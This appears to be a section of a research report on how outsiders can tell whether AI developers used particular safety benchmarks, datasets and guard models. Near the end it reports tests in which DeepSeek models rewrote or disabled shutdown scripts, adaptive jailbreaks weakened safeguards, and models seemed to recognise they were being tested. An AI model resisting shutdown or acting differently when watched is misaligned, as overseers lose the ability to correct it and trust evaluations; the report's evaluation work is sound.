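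NVIDIA's citation of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard deserves the caution that archaeologists sometimes apply to a single find. At Et-Tell, the supposed site of the biblical city of Ai, they found a few pottery fragments that might have come from the period in question. Wallach reports that they dismissed the fragments as out of place after further digging.

False mentions are easier to correct than silence because a researcher can read the passage, check whether the developer reported its own result and how it obtained that result, and record the level of use. Where the wording is unclear, as in *ThinkGuard*'s statement that Llama Guard 2 "used" BeaverTails, the researcher can leave the case out of the minimum count without classing the developer as a non-user.

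## What other traces show that a tool was used?

A safety tool can leave traces outside a developer's safety documents, for example in released code, a licence notice or the way a chatbot withdraws an answer. Some of these traces identify the tool, while others show only that the developer used a tool of that kind. Outsiders can seldom learn more about the filter on a hosted service than that it exists.

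### Code and configuration files

Code is the best evidence of exactly how a developer ran a test. A HarmBench score depends on the judge model and the length of the answers, and the software can't run until someone sets both. The Allen Institute for AI has released its safety testing software, so anyone can look up which judge it uses for each test. Similar code from DeepSeek would have shown its switch from HarmBench's own judge to GPT-4o in a line or two.

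On its own, code shows only that a developer's software can run a tool. Test suites often contain dozens of tests, and the developer may never have run some of them on a given model. If the developer also releases output files, or if the settings match its published scores, the code can establish that the developer ran the tool and whether the developer changed anything.

DeepSeek's released code for V3 runs the model but does not test it. The code requires a package called safetensors, which a careless keyword search might count as a safety tool. Safetensors is a file format for model weights that protects the user's computer from malicious code hidden in a file. It has no effect on the model's answers.

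### Repository metadata

When a developer fills in the training-dataset field on a model's Hugging Face page, Hugging Face also lists the model on the dataset's page, so a researcher can look on the BeaverTails page for models trained on it. A listing is good evidence that the dataset was used in training, because the developer has no obvious reason to list a dataset it didn't use.

The training dataset field in a model card can mislead readers about who used the data and why. The card for the retrained version of Qwen3-1.7B lists a dataset called "sft-harm-data", but someone other than Alibaba retrained the model, so the dataset is no evidence about Alibaba. The name is also ambiguous, since people use harmful examples both to teach a model to refuse and to remove its refusals.

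Other companies' pages about a model can disclose as little as the developer's. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) is a card for a model that NVIDIA hosts but didn't build. Its four fields for how DeepSeek collected and labelled its training and test data are all marked "Undisclosed". That is more informative than a missing field, because it rules out the possibility that DeepSeek had nothing to report. According to the card, DeepSeek also used "distillation" in training, but this refers to merging DeepSeek's own specialist models into one, not to copying from another company.

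### Licences

Some licences require a developer to reveal what it used. Under Meta's licences for Llama 3.1 and 3.3, anyone who uses a Llama model or its outputs to train another model, and then distributes that model, must give it a name that begins with "Llama". Llama Guard 3 has the same licence as Llama 3.1, so a developer that trained on Llama Guard's labels would arguably have to follow this rule.

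DeepSeek retrained two Llama models on R1's answers and called them DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The names are good evidence that DeepSeek built on Meta's models, although Llama is a general-purpose model, not a safety tool. "Llama" comes near the end of both names, so a search for names that start with "Llama", as Meta's rule requires, would miss them.

Most safety tools' licences reveal less. HarmBench's MIT licence requires a notice only in copies of the software, so a company that runs HarmBench internally never has to publish one. The BeaverTails licence forbids commercial use, so a company might avoid the dataset or use it without disclosing that. A missing notice is therefore very weak evidence that a developer didn't use a tool.

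### Papers by a developer's staff

Alibaba's chatbot cards don't mention HarmBench, but its staff named it in their paper on Qwen3Guard. Papers like this can show that a developer ran a tool, and sometimes how it was set up. The best evidence that WildGuard was used in a live system comes from a paper about the DEF CON event. The paper describes the setup in enough detail to reveal a mistake in it.

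Researchers also work on projects that have nothing to do with their employer's products, and they change jobs. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studies the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and its training data. Its first page mentions Anthropic and OpenAI because two of the researchers moved there after doing the work at Google DeepMind. A program that matched company names with tool names would wrongly record both companies as users of the Allen Institute's data.

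### Tool makers' records and government filings

Companies that sell safety tools often name their customers, which can be evidence that a developer used a tool no model card mentions. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before release, but doesn't identify the software they used. A customer list doesn't identify the software either, and may include companies that only tried the product or bought it for an unrelated team.

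A list of models tested on a benchmark doesn't necessarily show which developers used it. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* notes that CAICT, the Chinese government think tank, included DeepSeek-VL-Chat in its tests at the end of 2024, but those are third-party scores because CAICT ran the tests. A benchmark's own records can also miss users, because developers can run a public test without telling its makers. Two other Chinese safety benchmarks, SuperCLUE-Safety and Flames, had not been updated for well over a year when ChinAI checked them in 2025, but companies could still have been using them.

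Stanford probably tested R1 without DeepSeek's filter, a point that DeepSeek left open in *Nature*. R1 scored 0.47 on HarmBench in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), a copy of Stanford's results from that November. DeepSeek reported scores of 35.0 out of 100 without the filter and 89.3 with it. Stanford's score is much closer to the unfiltered one, although Stanford and DeepSeek used different judges.

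China's public registry of algorithms listed 3,739 generative AI products by 2025, according to ChinAI. Since China's standard requires classifiers and keyword lists, a registered chatbot very probably has a filter. But the registry doesn't show whose filter it is, and the company's detailed safety report goes only to the regulator. The registry also lists products rather than developers, and many of the products are presumably apps built on another company's model.

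### Was the model trained on a particular dataset?

If a developer releases a model's weights, researchers can look for traces of the training data in the model itself. The basic method, membership inference, is to give the model a passage and measure how well it predicts each word. Models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better, so researchers treat a score above some threshold as a sign that the passage was in the training data.

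The signal is weak. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 versions of the method on OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a passage from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The best versions averaged only 0.68. One of them, among the simplest tested, adjusts the model's prediction score for how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the passage.

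An AUC of 0.68 is too low to tell reliably whether a single passage was in the training data. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of passages from outside the training data will catch only about 16% of the passages in it.

Dataset inference tries to overcome this by pooling many passages. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the signal from individual passages fades as models grow and train on more data with fewer repetitions, so recent work combines the signals from a whole dataset. Suppose a researcher compares *n* passages from a suspected dataset with *n* similar passages that the developer can't have seen. The gap between the two averages, in standard errors, is roughly

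$$z\approx d\sqrt{n/2}$$

where *d* is the gap in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.68 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.66, so 100 passages of each kind would give a *z* of 4.7, which is very unlikely to be chance. BeaverTails is easily large enough for this.

Finding fair passages for comparison is much harder. Shi and colleagues found that the AUC could change by up to 0.42 when the two groups differed in style, date or quality. Pooling makes this worse because a constant difference in style doesn't average out. If a researcher compared BeaverTails with newly written questions, a large *z* might mean only that the new questions were worded differently. The best comparison would be with unpublished questions that the makers of BeaverTails wrote at the same time.

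Barbero and colleagues avoided the comparison problem by getting the model to produce training data. They gave OLMo 2 only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Developers usually introduce such markers late in training, so the model tends to continue with something like its fine-tuning examples. The researchers generated a million samples and searched the 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the one closest in meaning to each. In one match, the model had reproduced an arithmetic question with different multiple-choice options. The two versions scored 0.986 for similarity in meaning but only 0.699 in a letter-by-letter comparison. The researchers estimated that matching letters would have missed at least nine-tenths of the copied data.

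A researcher could do the same with DeepSeek's open weights and search the results for BeaverTails questions. Several close copies would be strong evidence that the model was trained on the data. They wouldn't prove that DeepSeek had downloaded BeaverTails, because the questions could also have come from a web page or from another model's answers. Barbero and colleagues point out that a model trained on another model's output is partly trained on the other model's training data.

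It isn't clear how well any of this works for safety data. The fine-tuning examples in *OLMo-Detect* are general chat and mathematics. Barbero and colleagues include safety data in what they call alignment data, but they searched OLMo 2's fine-tuning examples as a single set. Shi and colleagues found curated mathematics problems far easier to detect than anything else they tested, so questions about crime or self-harm may be harder to detect.

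### Was the model trained on another model's answers?

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tested whether one model, the student, had trained on the answers of another, the teacher. They found that the student alone reveals little, because some teachers' answers are easy for any model to predict. So they compared the student with an earlier model from the same family:

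$$f=\ell_R(y)-\ell_S(y)$$

Here *y* is an answer written by a possible teacher, and *ℓ* is the average error a model makes in predicting it. *S* is the student and *R* is its predecessor. A high *f* means the student predicts the teacher's answers much better than its predecessor did. The researchers calculate *f* for each possible teacher and pick the teacher with the highest value.

| Task | Correct | By guessing |
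|---|---|---|
| Pick the teacher from four candidates, for 19 models trained as a test | 100% | 25% |
| Decide whether the teacher is among the candidates, after calibrating on that teacher | 82.9% | 50% |
| The same, with a teacher not used for calibration | 60.5% | 50% |
| Decide whether the teacher is among the candidates, for seven public models trained on R1's answers | 92.9% | 50% |
| Pick R1 from ten candidates, using only its final answers and not its reasoning | 0% | 10% |

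The method is excellent at picking the right teacher from a list known to include it. An investigator of a real model doesn't know whether the list includes the right teacher, and often can't calibrate the method on that teacher either. The relevant figure is then 60.5%, which is not much better than a coin toss. With an unfamiliar teacher, the method also named a wrong one for five of the 19 models when the researchers removed the real teacher from the list.

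Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on models whose history is disputed. It ranked OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview near the top for DeepSeek-R1. It ranked R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview highest for OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the only earlier open OpenAI model it could be compared with was GPT-2 XL, from 2019. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the R1 result is too tentative to contradict DeepSeek's denial that it copied OpenAI's reasoning examples.

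These methods would work even less well for safety tools. A guard model such as Llama Guard doesn't write answers for another model to imitate. If a developer used it to remove bad examples from its training data, the remaining data would contain no text from Llama Guard to match. If an American chatbot wrote refusals to train a Chinese model, there would be more text to match, but refusals are short and often lack the reasoning that the method depends on.

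*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a method that needs only the student's weights, not the teacher's, which would help when the suspected teacher is a closed model. But Rawat and colleagues describe it as work on image models, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

The owner of a teacher model can make detection easier by planting a fingerprint, a slight bias in the choice of words that a student picks up in training. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) uses a stand-in for the student to choose the words most likely to leave a detectable trace. In tests covering mathematics, dialogue and code, the method gave stronger detection than earlier fingerprints did, with little loss of quality, even when the researchers didn't know the student's design. A fingerprint works only if the owner planted it before the student trained,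 so planting one now can't help with past models. A guard model that answers in one word also has almost no room for a fingerprint.

### Why similar refusals prove little

Two chatbots may refuse in nearly the same words for several ordinary reasons, so the similarity doesn't prove that their developers used the same tool. DeepSeek has acknowledged, as quoted by Stanford CRFM, that web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. A model could learn OpenAI's way of refusing from those pages even if its developer never used an OpenAI product. Developers also train on the same public chat data and build on one another's models. DeepSeek's smaller R1 models, for example, may have kept refusals from the Qwen or Llama models they were built on.

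Suppose 90% of models trained on an American chatbot's refusals use a certain phrase, and 80% of other models do too. If there was a 50% chance beforehand that a developer had trained its model on those refusals, seeing the model use the phrase would raise the chance only to 53%. An unusual phrase would be better evidence, particularly if it included a mistake or another company's name. Even then, it would be evidence only that a chatbot wrote the refusals, not that the developer used a guard model, a benchmark or a judge.

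### What can outsiders learn from a hosted service?

In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's chatbot saw answers on politically sensitive subjects appear and then vanish, so they could tell that something was checking answers after the model had started writing them. Outsiders learned of V3's role only from DeepSeek's report in *Nature*; nobody could have worked it out from the vanishing answers.

Systematic tests, such as Concordia AI's November 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, can measure how well these safeguards work. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the 84-page report covers 36 evaluations: 16 of dangerous capabilities, 13 of behaviour and seven of resistance to attack. DeepSeek paid for the work, but Concordia AI says the company didn't help design the tests or interpret the results and couldn't veto the findings.

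Concordia AI tested the model with and without additional guardrails. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points and helped most with biological risks. In tests of whether the model would allow a shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

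These effects are large, so the safeguards clearly help, but Concordia AI's published summary doesn't identify who made them. The same improvement could come from DeepSeek's own V3, Llama Guard or a filter that another company added.

The safeguard may be an instruction in the prompt rather than a separate model. Fangcun AI tested a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, in October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. The added instruction made at least as much difference in Fangcun AI's test as the guardrails did in Concordia AI's. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but an outsider who saw only the improvement couldn't tell whether it came from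 a guard model or an added instruction.

Fangcun AI used DeepSeek's public API, so its test measured the model and any filter together. Because DeepSeek releases its weights, a tester could run the same prompts on a downloaded copy and treat the difference in results as the effect of the service's safeguards, provided both were the same version with the same settings.

Open guard models allow a more specific test. A tester could collect prompts that Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard classify differently, send them to a hosted chatbot and record which ones it blocks. If the blocks closely matched one guard model's classifications, including its mistakes, the service would probably be using that model or a close relative. The test would work poorly on the filter DeepSeek described in *Nature*, because a message without a listed keyword never reaches the reviewing model. It would also fail if the developer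 had retrained the guard model or if the chatbot itself refused most of the prompts.

Both testing groups warn that DeepSeek's models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in normal use. Concordia AI noticed this especially on two benchmarks it calls Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance, which appear to be public tests from the American organisations Anthropic and Palisade Research. If so, an assessment that DeepSeek commissioned from a Chinese organisation included American safety tests. This still counts as scoring by a third party, because DeepSeek didn't run or choose the tests. But American tools can affect a Chinese developer this way without appearing in any of its model cards.

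### Which traces are strongest?

The ranking depends on the level of use. Released code is better than a paper for learning how a developer changed a test, because a paper's summary can leave out a setting that the code must contain. For use in training, a developer's own statement is better than any statistical test, given the error rates above. Deployment is the hardest level to establish, because most traces show that there is a filter but not its name. The table leaves out download and citation counts because they measure interest in a tool, not use by a named developer.

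| Level of use | Strongest trace | Second | Weaker traces, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | Bibliography of a staff paper | Link or comment in released code | None |
| Scored by a third party | Tester's report naming the tool and the model version | Leaderboard entry | Press report |
| Run | Staff paper with the developer's own scores | Released code with output files | Tool maker's customer list; code without output files |
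| Run with changes | Released code and configuration files | Staff paper describing the changes | None |
| Used in training | Dataset field or licence notice from the developer | Close copies of the data in the model's output | Dataset inference; distillation tests; similar refusals |
| Deployed | Staff paper describing the live system | Supplier's statement that the developer confirms | Blocks that match a guard model's mistakes; tests with and without safeguards; withdrawn answers; entry in China's registry |
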